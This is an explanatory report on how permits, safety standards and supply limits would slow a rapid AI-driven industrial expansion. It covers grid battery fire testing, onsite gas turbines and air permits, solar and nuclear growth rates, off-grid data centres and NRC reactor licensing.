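On 18 September 2026 the ruins of the Moss Landing battery plant caught fire again when charged modules ignited on their own. Crews had not been able to remove the modules because they stood against a wall that might have collapsed. The fire chief put their number at roughly 1,200 according to *Moss Landing's burned battery plant is on fire — again* (Becker and Reyes-Velarde, 2026), and at 1,500 according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials told nearby residents to stay indoors for part of the day. The earlier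 fire burned for two days, and the clean-up should last until mid-2027, two and a half years after it.

The first fire led the state commission to adopt maintenance and operating standards for batteries and to require emergency plans. Vistra withdrew a proposal for another large battery at Morro Bay, and Monterey County began drafting its own ordinance. Canary Media's *Vistra’s Moss Landing grid battery is on fire yet again* (2026) calls the building and battery design outdated. Developers now mostly put batteries in separate outdoor containers, and many use iron phosphate cells, which are less prone to thermal runaway than NMC cells but still vent explosive gas when it occurs.

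### From a burning cell to a permit

An American grid battery normally goes through four steps, and similar names make two of them easy to confuse.

| Step | What it is | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UL 9540 | Safety standard for the complete system: cells, controls, cooling, enclosure | A laboratory lists the design |
| UL 9540A | Test method that measures how fire and gas spread | A laboratory reports the results |
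| NFPA 855 | Rules for installing batteries: size, spacing, gas and explosion control, emergency plans | Law only where a state or city adopts it, directly or through its fire code |
| Site approval | Check of the listing, test report and plans for one place | The local code official |

In a UL 9540A test, the laboratory heats one cell until it goes into thermal runaway, and records the temperatures and the gas released. It then finds out how many cells in a module must fail before the fire spreads to their neighbours. Under the first five editions, it then repeated the test in a full rack, and in a mock installation if the results were bad enough. The American Clean Power Association (ACP), a trade group, notes in its *ESS Codes and Standards Overview* (2023) that the method had no pass or fail criteria.

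The local official therefore had to judge what the numbers meant for a particular site. UL (2020) wrote a checklist to help. Its items include whether nearby walls stayed within 97°C of the surrounding temperature and whether neighbouring units stayed below the temperature at which their cells would vent.

NFPA 855 makes the test hard to avoid. Its basic rules limit each group of batteries to 50 kilowatt-hours and require three feet between groups, unless fire tests justify larger groups or closer spacing. One modern container holds around 5,000 kilowatt-hours, a hundred times the limit.

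### What the 2026 edition changed

The National Fire Protection Association approved work on NFPA 855 in 2016, so the McMicken explosion did not prompt it, although the first edition came out after the explosion. The newest edition responds more directly to past fires by adding a large-scale fire test. According to ACP's *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), the main reason for the test is that some products had caught fire despite good UL 9540A results.

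The older method started with the failure of a single cell, which is rare. ACP cites estimates ranging from one cell in 10 million to one in a billion, the latter from the manufacturer CATL. A site with 200 containers of 5,000 cells each has a million cells, so its chance of containing a bad cell would be roughly 10% at the first rate and 0.1% at the second. Most failures with a known cause started in other ways, for example when rainwater or leaking coolant caused electrical arcs across several cells at once.

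In the new test, a laboratory sets fire to a whole enclosure and lets it burn with all suppression equipment disabled. The maker must show that the fire does not start thermal runaway in surrounding enclosures placed at the smallest spacing it recommends. Because the test assumes a fire regardless of cause, it partly addresses the worry that the cause of the Moss Landing fire is unknown. It provides less information about smoke. ACP points out that the UL procedure requires only temperature readings, although people who live near a battery also care about toxic gas.

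NFPA 855 changed in other ways too:

- Most projects now need a hazard mitigation analysis, an engineer's study of what happens if parts of the system fail. Earlier editions required one only in certain cases, such as a battery above the size limits.
- Designers must prevent gas from reaching an explosive concentration, or prove an alternative by testing. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, explains that panels which merely release the pressure of an explosion no longer suffice as the main protection.
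- Owners must review emergency plans and train responders every year, and critical safety systems need backup power.

UL published a sixth edition of UL 9540A in March 2026 that includes the large-scale test. According to UL Solutions, the testing company, this test has pass-fail criteria, so UL 9540A is no longer entirely a method without a pass mark. CSA Group, a rival standards body, had proposed adding its own large-scale test to the rule in an amendment that NFPA (2025) put out for comment. UL Solutions says UL 9540A is the only fire test the rule's 2026 edition will cite.

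The Moss Landing fire added pressure for large-scale testing, according to IndustryWeek, but work on the tests had already begun. CSA had published its first version in late 2024, and the NFPA draft that made large-scale testing compulsory appeared only a month after the fire.

Many places still enforce editions of the NFPA 855 standard older than the 2026 one (Anthrathodiyil, *NFPA 855*, 2026). California's current fire code, for example, builds on the 2024 International Fire Code, which cites the 2023 edition. There seems to be no public list of places that have adopted the 2026 edition. Even where it hasn't been adopted, developers may have to meet it if a local official asks for the newest tests.

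### A new cabinet from cell test to switch-on

Suppose a company designs a new outdoor battery cabinet and wants to install it at two sites. The durations here are illustrative.

| Step | Months | If the cell supplier changes | At the second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and module fire tests | 3 | Repeat | Reuse |
| Large-scale fire test | 3 | Repeat, unless the laboratory accepts the old result | Reuse |
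| Other tests and UL 9540 listing | 3 | Repeat in part, about 1 month | Reuse |
| Hazard analysis and emergency plan | 2 | Revise for unfinished sites | Repeat |
| Plan review and permit | 4 | Revise for unfinished sites | Repeat |
| Construction | 6 | No change | Repeat |
| Final inspection and connection | 1 | No change | Repeat |

The first site takes 22 months if the steps are done one after another, though the owner could start on the permit while the laboratory is still testing. The second site takes 13 months because the nine-month product approval does not have to be repeated.

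Switching to a new cell supplier requires up to seven months of laboratory work, because the new cells may vent at a lower temperature or give off more gas, and the explosion protection depends on both. If a loop improved its cells every year, makers would spend much of each year testing, so they would probably combine several changes into one round of tests, or test cells from several suppliers at the outset.

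The finished battery sits idle during the final month of inspection and connection. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, this delay raises its effective cost by about 5%.

### How often batteries fail

EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, keeps the standard list of battery failures, the *BESS Failure Incident Database*. It covers grid and commercial batteries worldwide but not home batteries. EPRI reports that the failure rate fell 99% between 2018 and 2025. The rate is the number of incidents in a year divided by all the capacity installed up to then.

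In an earlier version of the figures, EPRI counted 16 incidents in 2018, 14 in 2019, and then 4, 11, 12 and 15 in 2020 through 2023. The rate fell from about 9.2 incidents per gigawatt in 2018 to about 0.2 in 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage failure incident rate dropped 97% between 2018 and 2023*. There were nearly as many incidents in 2023 as in 2018, so nearly all of the fall in the rate comes from a roughly thirtyfold growth in capacity.

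That is still an improvement, because thirty times as many batteries of unchanged quality would have had roughly thirty times as many fires. But 2018 was a bad year to use as a baseline, because South Korea had a cluster of fires in 2018 and 2019, after a surge of installations without robust safety standards. Utility Dive reports that an expert panel there blamed poor installation and missing protection systems. The Korean case is the closest thing to a test of fast growth under weak rules.

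The database also relies heavily on English-language media, and it counts a smouldering container as one incident, the same as Moss Landing. Much of the objection from residents and local officials concerns large fires like Moss Landing. In *Another Moss Landing Fire*, Hannula and Guild quote the county supervisor Glenn Church, who wants batteries to be safe "at all times", including during a clean-up. Dustin Mulvaney, an environmental studies professor quoted by Becker and Reyes-Velarde, treats Moss Landing as an example of how not to build batteries, which is also roughly the industry's view. A low average incident rate is little comfort to a town where a large fire happens, and firefighters must attend every fire whatever the rate.

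A growth loop would make the number of fires matter more. If battery capacity doubled every 1.2 years, the failure rate would have to halve every 1.2 years to keep that number level. The rate halved about once a year between 2018 and 2023, but the easiest fixes may already have been made. At the 2023 rate, 10,000 gigawatts of batteries, roughly the capacity of all the world's power plants today, would have 2,000 incidents a year.

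### One listing, many permits

In the United States, fire codes generally require grid batteries to have a UL 9540 listing, which is a product certification, and the local official can refuse a battery without one. The European Union's 2023 Batteries Regulation lets makers assess the safety of stationary batteries themselves, though a notified body will have to verify the batteries' carbon footprint once the carbon footprint rules apply. Owners in both places still need permission for the site.

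The American listing looks manageable for a growth loop because makers can reuse it for every identical cabinet and private laboratories can build more fire-test sites. Site approval is harder to expand because owners must seek it for each site, and it depends on fire departments that may see one large battery in a decade. Owners can limit the number of reviews by building bigger sites, since a site with 200 containers needs one permit, the same as a site with 20.

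California's record suggests that such rules can coexist with fast growth. The state had about 770 megawatts of batteries in 2019 and more than 21,000 by August 2026, an average doubling time of 1.4 years. Growth was fastest when the fleet was small, and a loop would have to sustain that pace from a much larger base.

Local moratoria are harder to plan around because a town that stops accepting applications blocks every design, whether or not it is listed. Southold and Southampton in New York adopted moratoria in 2023, as did Solano County in California in 2024. Nobody seems to keep a reliable national count. Most moratoria are temporary and meant to give officials time to write rules, but together they can push projects into fewer places.

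States can overrule cities and counties. California's Assembly Bill 205, passed in 2022, lets developers of large batteries apply to the state's Energy Commission instead of the county, and the commission is supposed to decide within 270 days of receiving a complete application. Church complains to KCBX that state law "really limits" what cities and counties can do. For a loop, one state office with enough staff would be easier to expand than hundreds of local ones. But that office would also have to approve batteries over neighbors' objections, which have become more common since the Moss Landing fire.

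## Onsite gas turbines: one engine core, two approval regimes

A factory facing a long wait for a grid connection can generate its own electricity with a gas turbine. The machine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor and a generator. A jet engine works in much the same way but produces thrust. The American company Boom Supersonic is developing both. Its ground turbine, Superpower, needs no product certification, but Symphony, the engine for its planned supersonic airliner Overture, needs a type certificate before it can carry passengers.

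### What the aircraft engine must prove

Both machines have the same core, with a six-stage high-pressure compressor and a single-stage high-pressure turbine, according to the Russian article *Сверхзвуковой пассажирский самолет Overture становится ближе к реальности* (2026). Their low-pressure parts differ, and the aircraft version is much lighter. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports Boom's claim that the two share more than 75% of their parts.

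In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft engines. Most of what it demands has little purpose on the ground:

| Requirement | What the engine maker does | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Runs the engine for 150 hours in six-hour cycles that include take-off power, then takes it apart | Wear still matters, but 150 hours is too short to show much of it |
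| Blade containment | Breaks off a fan blade at full speed; the engine must hold the pieces and not catch fire | Superpower has no fan, and a heavy enclosure can protect people from other broken blades |
| Bird strike | Fires birds of up to 3.65 kg into the engine; after a flock of smaller birds, it must keep 75% of its thrust | Filters cover the air intake |
| Control software | Traces every requirement through the code and its tests | The controller can usually make the turbine safe by cutting off the fuel |

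An airliner's engines run at take-off power for a few minutes of each flight, while a generator may run near full power for most of the year. Buyers of ground turbines therefore want a record of thousands of hours in service, and insurers may be wary of a turbine without one.

New ground turbines sometimes fail. In 2018, GE found that oxidation was shortening the life of blades in its newest large turbines. A blade had already broken at a power station in Texas, and GE set aside $480 million for repairs across several models. The failure led to repair costs and lost electricity, but a similar one in flight could have endangered passengers.

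### Jet engines that became generators

Power companies have used jet engines on the ground since about 1960, in machines called aeroderivative turbines. GE's LM6000 shares most of its parts with the CF6-80C2, which powers many Boeing 747s and 767s. ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, rebuilds cores from retired CF6 engines as 48-megawatt generators. At the end of 2025, the engine-leasing company FTAI Aviation announced plans to convert more than 100 of the smaller CFM56 engines a year.

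All these machines come from engines that had already passed certification and flown for years, so buyers knew a good deal about how the cores wear. Superpower, by contrast, will go into service before Symphony, its aircraft counterpart. Boom expects experience on the ground to help it develop Symphony, and finding faults there could save time, but the FAA will still require tests of the aircraft engine itself.

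Retired engines are also a limited resource. They could help a growth loop through its first years, but airlines retire only so many.

### How far Boom has got

Boom first fired a prototype core on 21 November 2026. It worked on the second attempt, though Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, had put the odds of success below 50%. New Atlas reports that the core reached 6,500 revolutions a minute in a deliberately short run, while nearly 2,000 sensors recorded data. The test showed that the compressor, combustor and turbine could work together, but it did not measure how much electricity a complete machine would generate or how long it would last.

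Boom Supersonic's product page, *Superpower*, lists an output of 42 megawatts at air temperatures up to 110°F (43°C), 39% efficiency and installation in "days, not years". These are only the company's claims, because nobody has yet run a complete Superpower.

Boom expects to test the complete engine and deliver the first units around the middle of 2027. Aircraft engines take much longer to get from first run to certification. The LEAP, which powers many Airbus A320neos, took 26 months and the larger GE9X took more than four years, even though their makers had decades of experience. AVweb's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* mentions certification as a remaining step only for Symphony. Boom's target for Overture was 2029, but Scholl now says it may be a year or two late.

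Not needing certification also let Boom enter the market quickly. In Boom Supersonic's *AI needs more power than the grid can deliver*, Scholl recalls that the company went from the idea to a signed deal and the start of manufacturing in about three months. Boom Supersonic (2025) announced that deal in December 2025, with Crusoe, a data-centre developer, ordering 29 turbines of 42 megawatts each, about 1.21 gigawatts in total. Boom put its order backlog at more than $1.25 billion, which is about $43 million per turbine, or just over $1,000 per kilowatt.

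The order collapsed in September 2026. Cadena 3's *Crusoe abandona un plan de $1.25B para usar turbinas Boom* reports that Scholl said turbines were no longer part of Crusoe's main near-term power supply. But Crusoe said it would keep using turbines, "just not Boom's", and is building a 900-megawatt data centre in Texas that will run on onsite gas turbines. Business NC's *Boom finds data center customer for its engine tech* reports that Crusoe had also ordered 29 turbines from the established maker GE Vernova in 2025. Crusoe has not said publicly that it lost confidence in Boom's new design, so the reason for the cancellation is unclear.

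Scholl says other, unnamed customers will receive about 250 megawatts in 2027, which would be six turbines. Boom will at least have generators for them, since Baker Hughes (2026) lists firm orders for 31 generators, with deliveries from mid-2026 to 2028.

### Emission limits and the air permit

Most regulation of a ground turbine applies at the site. In the United States, the main federal rule limits nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets the limits, in parts per million of exhaust, for new turbines burning natural gas. They apply to turbines whose construction started after 13 December 2024.

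| Turbine | Approximate electrical output | Running above 45% of capacity over a year | Running less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 5 MW | 25 | 25 |
| Medium | 5–90 MW | 15 | 25 |
| Large | Over 90 MW | 5 | 9 or 25, depending on efficiency |
| Temporary, small or medium | Up to 90 MW | 25 | 25 |

A Superpower unit would be a medium turbine, with a nitrogen oxide limit of 15 parts per million if it powered a factory around the clock. The limit of 5 for large turbines is based on using a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, while medium turbines can comply by controlling combustion. A one-gigawatt plant with 24 Superpowers would therefore have a looser federal limit than one with a few large turbines, though its permit could still require catalysts.

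Temporary turbines face a looser limit than heavily used permanent ones and require much less monitoring. The owner must keep proof that the manufacturer has certified the turbine to 25 parts per million. EPA relies on that certification, plus a performance test every five years once the turbine is more than five years old. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, and the owner cannot extend the limit by replacing it with another temporary unit.

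EPA also exempts portable turbines that count as "nonroad engines" under the Clean Air Act's mobile-source provisions. But makers of nonroad engines normally need an EPA certificate before selling them, so the exemption may replace site rules with product certification.

The 2026 rule is weaker than EPA's 2024 proposal, which would have required catalysts on more turbines, according to Mondaq's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards For New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. EPA expects the rule to prevent at most 296 tons of nitrogen oxides a year by 2032, and it put no monetary value on the health benefits. Stationary turbines must still meet limits on toxic gases such as formaldehyde, which EPA declined to lift in 2024. In September 2026, the agency repealed the carbon capture requirement for heavily used new turbines. Efficiency standards remain for now, but EPA has proposed repealing those too, according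 to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026).

Emission limits are separate from the air permit, which a state agency usually issues. At 15 parts per million, one Superpower running all year would emit about 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. In areas with clean air, a plant of this kind generally needs a major-source permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons a year, a threshold that three units would exceed. The agency has a year to decide once the application is complete. Large plants also need an operating permit, and states must charge fees that cover the cost of that programme. Those fees can pay for some extra staff as applications rise.

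In May 2026, EPA proposed letting companies start some foundations, building shells and utility connections before they have the construction permit, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). That would shorten projects without speeding up the permit.

The owner must also meet local noise and fire rules and find enough gas. A one-gigawatt plant at 39% efficiency would burn about 225 million cubic feet a day. If there is no suitable pipeline nearby, someone has to get permission for one and build it.

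European rules also treat the turbine and the plant separately. The maker of a gas turbine can normally declare that the turbine meets the rules for machinery. A plant needs an environmental permit if it burns fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts of heat or more, and a single Superpower turbine would burn more than twice that.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, ran turbines before it had air permits for them. It used as many as 35 at its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the civil rights organisation NAACP said they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

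The larger dispute is over xAI's turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which power its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit because the turbines would stay on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary". The company then installed at least 27 turbines between August and December, totalling at least 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint as described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that it had 69 there by October 2026.

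The NAACP sued in April 2026 on behalf of families living nearby. It alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it later put the figure for the enlarged plant above 5,000 tons. It links the pollution to asthma, heart disease and cancer. The estimate for 27 turbines is plausible, since 495 megawatts of turbines running all year at 25 parts per million would emit roughly that much. But this is an estimate of potential emissions, and the court has not ruled on actual emissions or harm. The alleged 1,700 tons is more than five times the yearly reduction that EPA expects from its new rule nationwide.

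Residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, calling the legal theories flawed, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

The Justice Department sided with xAI in the pollution case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security and that the government could end the suit by itself. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* notes that EPA had already contradicted the company's position in January.

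Brown accepted that the state had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but held that the court did not have to follow the state's interpretation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI is liable or must stop running the turbines while the case continues. The NAACP is seeking penalties that could exceed €100,000 a day for each violation.

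The company says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, which has an air permit for 41 turbines. By then, the site will have run on temporary turbines for almost two years, perhaps before any final judgment. The episode suggests that a rich company can avoid waiting for a permit if its state regulator agrees, though it risks penalties or a shutdown order. The permit also may not be the slowest step. Mississippi recently let some temporary turbines run for another five months because the permanent ones, already permitted, were late.

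### Full order books and scarce blades

Turbine makers cannot meet present demand. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 24 by 2028, so the queue was roughly four years of output. Some buyers of large turbines face waits of more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. If output instead doubled every 1.2 years, as in Binder's calculation that includes delays, GE Vernova's 20 gigawatts a year would grow to about 63 in two years.

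Blades for the hottest section of the turbine are among the hardest parts to get. In modern turbines they sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and air flowing through narrow passages inside them keeps them cool enough to work. To make one, a foundry forms a wax copy around a ceramic core and coats it in more ceramic. It melts out the wax, pours in a nickel alloy and cools the mould slowly from one end so that the metal solidifies as a single crystal. Few companies can do this reliably at scale. The largest, Howmet and Precision Castparts, also supply aircraft-engine makers, so airlines and power plants compete for the same capacity.

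Some buyers and new turbine makers have responded by casting their own blades. SpaceX has begun making turbine blades for xAI's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Boom Supersonic (2026) announced a foundry that would make single-crystal blades without the usual tooling, with the first parts due in 2027. Boom plans to build 25 turbines (about 1 gigawatt) in 2028 and 50 (about 2 gigawatts) in 2029. Even if it meets those targets, its 2029 output would be less than a tenth of what GE Vernova plans to make in 2028.

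AI and robots might expand foundries much faster than people do, and no regulator would have to approve the blades for use on the ground. Air permits would then matter more. A buyer facing a five-year wait for a turbine can spend one of those years getting a permit, with little added delay. If turbines arrived within months, they could sit idle while the state reviewed the site. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, a year of sitting idle would raise a turbine's effective cost by about 80%.

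## Power without new reactors

Gas turbines could power the first years of a growth loop, but not its whole expansion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the world's remaining oil is enough to build only about one more copy of today's factories, buildings and machines. Natural gas would become scarce once that stock had grown eight- to tenfold. Climate damage could force a change sooner. The loop would then have to run mostly on solar panels, wind turbines or nuclear reactors. Of these, only reactors need a national safety regulator's licence at every site.

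### The growth rate each energy source allows

Binder recalculates the maximum growth rate as if a single technology supplied the whole grid. He replaces the fossil fuels in every sector's inputs with electricity, assuming that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel because electric motors waste less energy than engines. This raises total electricity demand by 42%. The table's solar, wind and nuclear costs are 2030 projections from NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory. All the rates exclude consumption and construction delays and assume that plants run around the clock.

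| Energy source | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.19 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Choosing reactors over solar panels with batteries therefore saves about 0.15 years, or just under two months, per doubling. This difference compounds, so after ten years the nuclear economy would be about 148 times its starting size and the solar economy 90 times. At the costs NREL projected for 2035, the saving shrinks to about three weeks per doubling.

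Leaving out construction delays favours reactors. The newest American reactor project has a planned construction time of about five years. If equipment sits idle for half that time on average, growth of 0.50 a year multiplies its effective cost by about 3.5. For a solar farm that takes a year to build, the multiplier is about 1.25. Including these delays would probably put solar ahead.

### Storage for the night

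The solar result depends heavily on the batteries. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder says a real grid would need storage, transmission and backup that he does not model.

NREL's *Utility-Scale PV-Plus-Battery* describes a standard plant with 134 megawatts of panels and a four-hour battery, which can deliver its full rated power of 60 megawatts for four hours, or 240 megawatt-hours. In a sunny place, the panels might average a quarter of their rated power, about 33 megawatts. The battery could supply that much power for about seven hours. A long winter night has about 14 hours with little or no useful sun, so a factory running around the clock at that rate would need roughly twice as much storage, even in clear weather.

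Binder does not calculate growth with larger batteries, but his results allow a rough extension. The inverse of the growth rate behaves approximately like the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output. Adding four hours of storage raises it from 1.47 to 2.22 years. If every further hour adds the same amount, the results are:

| Hours of storage | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
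|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 2.6 |

On this estimate, solar matches nuclear at a little under three hours of storage. With eight hours of storage, reactors would save about eight months per doubling instead of two months. Cheaper batteries would narrow the gap, as would wind power, which is often available at night.

The loop could also need less storage if it ran some processes only in daylight. Mills that grind ore can stop at night, but an aluminium smelter cannot stop for long because the metal freezes in its cells. Idle machines slow growth. In Binder's fossil-fuelled economy, going from round-the-clock operation to today's working patterns cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.56. Daytime operation therefore suits processes that use a lot of electricity but little equipment.

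Shutting down at night makes little sense for computers or robots. Binder's $425,000 AI server draws about 12 kilowatts. At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, a battery to run it through a 14-hour night would cost about $34,000, or 8% of the server's price. For a $30,000 robot that draws one kilowatt, the battery would cost $2,800, or 9%. Storage costs more relative to the price of the equipment for smelters and chemical plants.

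### Energy payback as a speed limit

A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

Energy payback time limits growth even if every input except energy is unlimited. If the payback time is *T* years, a power system growing at rate *g* must use a fraction *gT* of its output to build new capacity. That fraction cannot exceed one, so *g* cannot exceed 1/*T*.

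In a later part of his series, Binder estimates a payback time for each sector, counting what it needs from all the others. He also excludes buildings and equipment that exist only for human workers, so his growth rates here are not comparable with those above. With today's mix of fuels, the payback time for electricity generation is about a month. In an all-electric economy running on today's solar panels, it rises to about 1.6 years, while machine-tool manufacturing stays at about a month. Electric power is then by far the slowest sector and cannot double in less than about 13 months.

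### A solar panel built to last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel protects it outdoors for decades. If a loop doubled its power supply every few months, most of its panels would always be new, and long life would matter much less. Binder therefore sketches a panel designed for one year of service. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite absorb different colours of light and convert about 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

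Each square metre of solar panel takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in little more than a day. The power converters, iron-air batteries and 1,000-kilometre transmission line take more energy to make than the panel, and including them raises that time to about ten days. Once Binder adds the energy and time needed to build the factories, the power supply could double every 16 days at most.

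Nobody has built this system. Binder assumes abundant robot labour, factories close together and decades of engineering progress. The perovskite would have to survive a year under thin plastic, and the catalyst in the batteries has so far worked for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present energy use. Binder also used an AI model to help size the components and factories. He thinks robots, chips and other complex machines might be harder to reproduce quickly than power equipment, in which case they would limit the speed of growth.

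At that speed, the power supply would grow about sixfold during one 42-day damp-heat test.

### Data centres that generate their own power

The closest current trial of off-grid solar power is the effort to supply AI data centres. In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The increase equals about 60 gigawatts of constant supply. Forecasts for AI alone range from 30 to 300 gigawatts by 2030, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), so no single figure deserves much weight.

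Many data center developers do not want to wait for a grid connection. *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026), a report by the law firm Troutman, says more of them are considering their own power plants, especially in Texas. They mostly choose gas, as xAI and Crusoe have done.

Five researchers from the software firm Paces, the developer Scale Microgrids and the payments company Stripe modelled off-grid systems of solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators. They summarise the results in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published in North American Clean Energy. A system that gets 44% of its energy from solar costs nearly the same as gas alone, and one that gets 90% costs $23 more per megawatt-hour. pv magazine reports that they also found the 90% system's electricity would be cheaper than that from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island. They think a well-planned project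 could start up within 12 to 18 months, compared with at least three years for a new gas plant and five or more for a grid connection. Scale Microgrids develops such systems and Paces sells software for choosing sites, so both firms could gain from the idea.

Avoiding delay matters more than saving the $23. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 83,000 of Binder's servers, and he expects each to earn about $140,000 a year in rent. A one-year delay would therefore lose around $12 billion in revenue, while the 90% system would add about $200 million a year in costs.

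*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares power options across the continental United States. Even if gas turbines arrived within 36 months, which the study treats as optimistic, solar with batteries would be the cheapest option in 55% of the area. In the study's preferred design, panels and batteries share a direct-current connection. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, apparently an earlier version of the study, found that this arrangement cuts system costs by 17%.

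*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about cost. It compares nine onsite technologies with grid electricity and finds none cheaper. An efficient gas plant can generate power for $47 per megawatt-hour, but supplying everything the site needs, including standby charges, raises the cost to about $114. Curcio agrees that connection queues, rather than electricity prices, now determine where companies can build data centres. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the first includes the cost of waiting for a connection in the cost of grid power. A growth loop would also have to build any new grid it needed.

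Solar gets expensive when it has to cover almost every hour. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon (2024) roughly modeled a system in which generators supply only 1% of the energy. In Yuma, Arizona, one of the sunniest American cities, the system cost about $7,000 per kilowatt of demand. The most recent large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $16,000 per kilowatt. Cloudier cities need more panels than Yuma.

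Working examples are still small. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes an off-grid system that Crusoe developed with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos. It powers a small data centre in Nevada using used electric-car batteries and solar panels laid flat on the ground. *In Alaska, a Data Center Inside a Power Plant Inside a Microgrid*, from NLR (formerly NREL), describes another small data centre, in Cordova, that runs on a local grid. Neither example shows that a gigawatt campus would run reliably through a bad winter.

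### Reactor licensing in late 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Recent applicants have used a two-step procedure. The company first applies for a construction permit for one site, and NRC staff review the preliminary safety case and the environmental effects. Once the commission authorises the permit, the company may build the plant, but it must submit a final safety analysis and obtain an operating licence before it can load fuel. Another procedure combines both steps in one licence and can use a design the NRC has already certified, such as Westinghouse's AP1000.

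In both procedures, every plant needs its own licence, even if it copies an earlier one. An aircraft type certificate, by contrast, covers every aircraft built to the same design. POWER magazine's *A Historic First* reports that when the commission authorised TerraPower's reactor in March 2026, it stressed that its decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026:

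| Plant | Permit issued | Review time | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming: one Natrium reactor | March | 18 months for the staff review, 24 from application to permit | 2030 or early 2031 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee: one BWRX-300 | September | 16–17 months from application | No construction date announced |
| Long Mott, Texas: four Xe-100s | November | 18 months | Early 2030s |

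These are fast reviews by past standards. The NRC had planned 27 months for Kemmerer, according to TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026). TerraPower attributes the faster review to the completeness of its application, a law Congress passed to modernise the NRC, and President Trump's executive orders. In one of those orders, from May 2025, Trump told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC had rushed the Kemmerer review and objected that the design lacks a conventional containment building.

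The review times also leave out years of preparation. TerraPower worked with NRC staff for more than four years before it got its permit, and Long Mott's developers began talking to the agency in 2018, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*.

A permit does not commit anyone to build, either. The chemical company Dow, which owns the Long Mott site, will consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, has announced no construction date (T&D World, *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*). It applied for its permit in the spring of 2025 (The Western Journal, *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*, 2026). All three plants will still need operating licences, as Kovaleski notes for Long Mott in *NRC issues first construction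 permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*.

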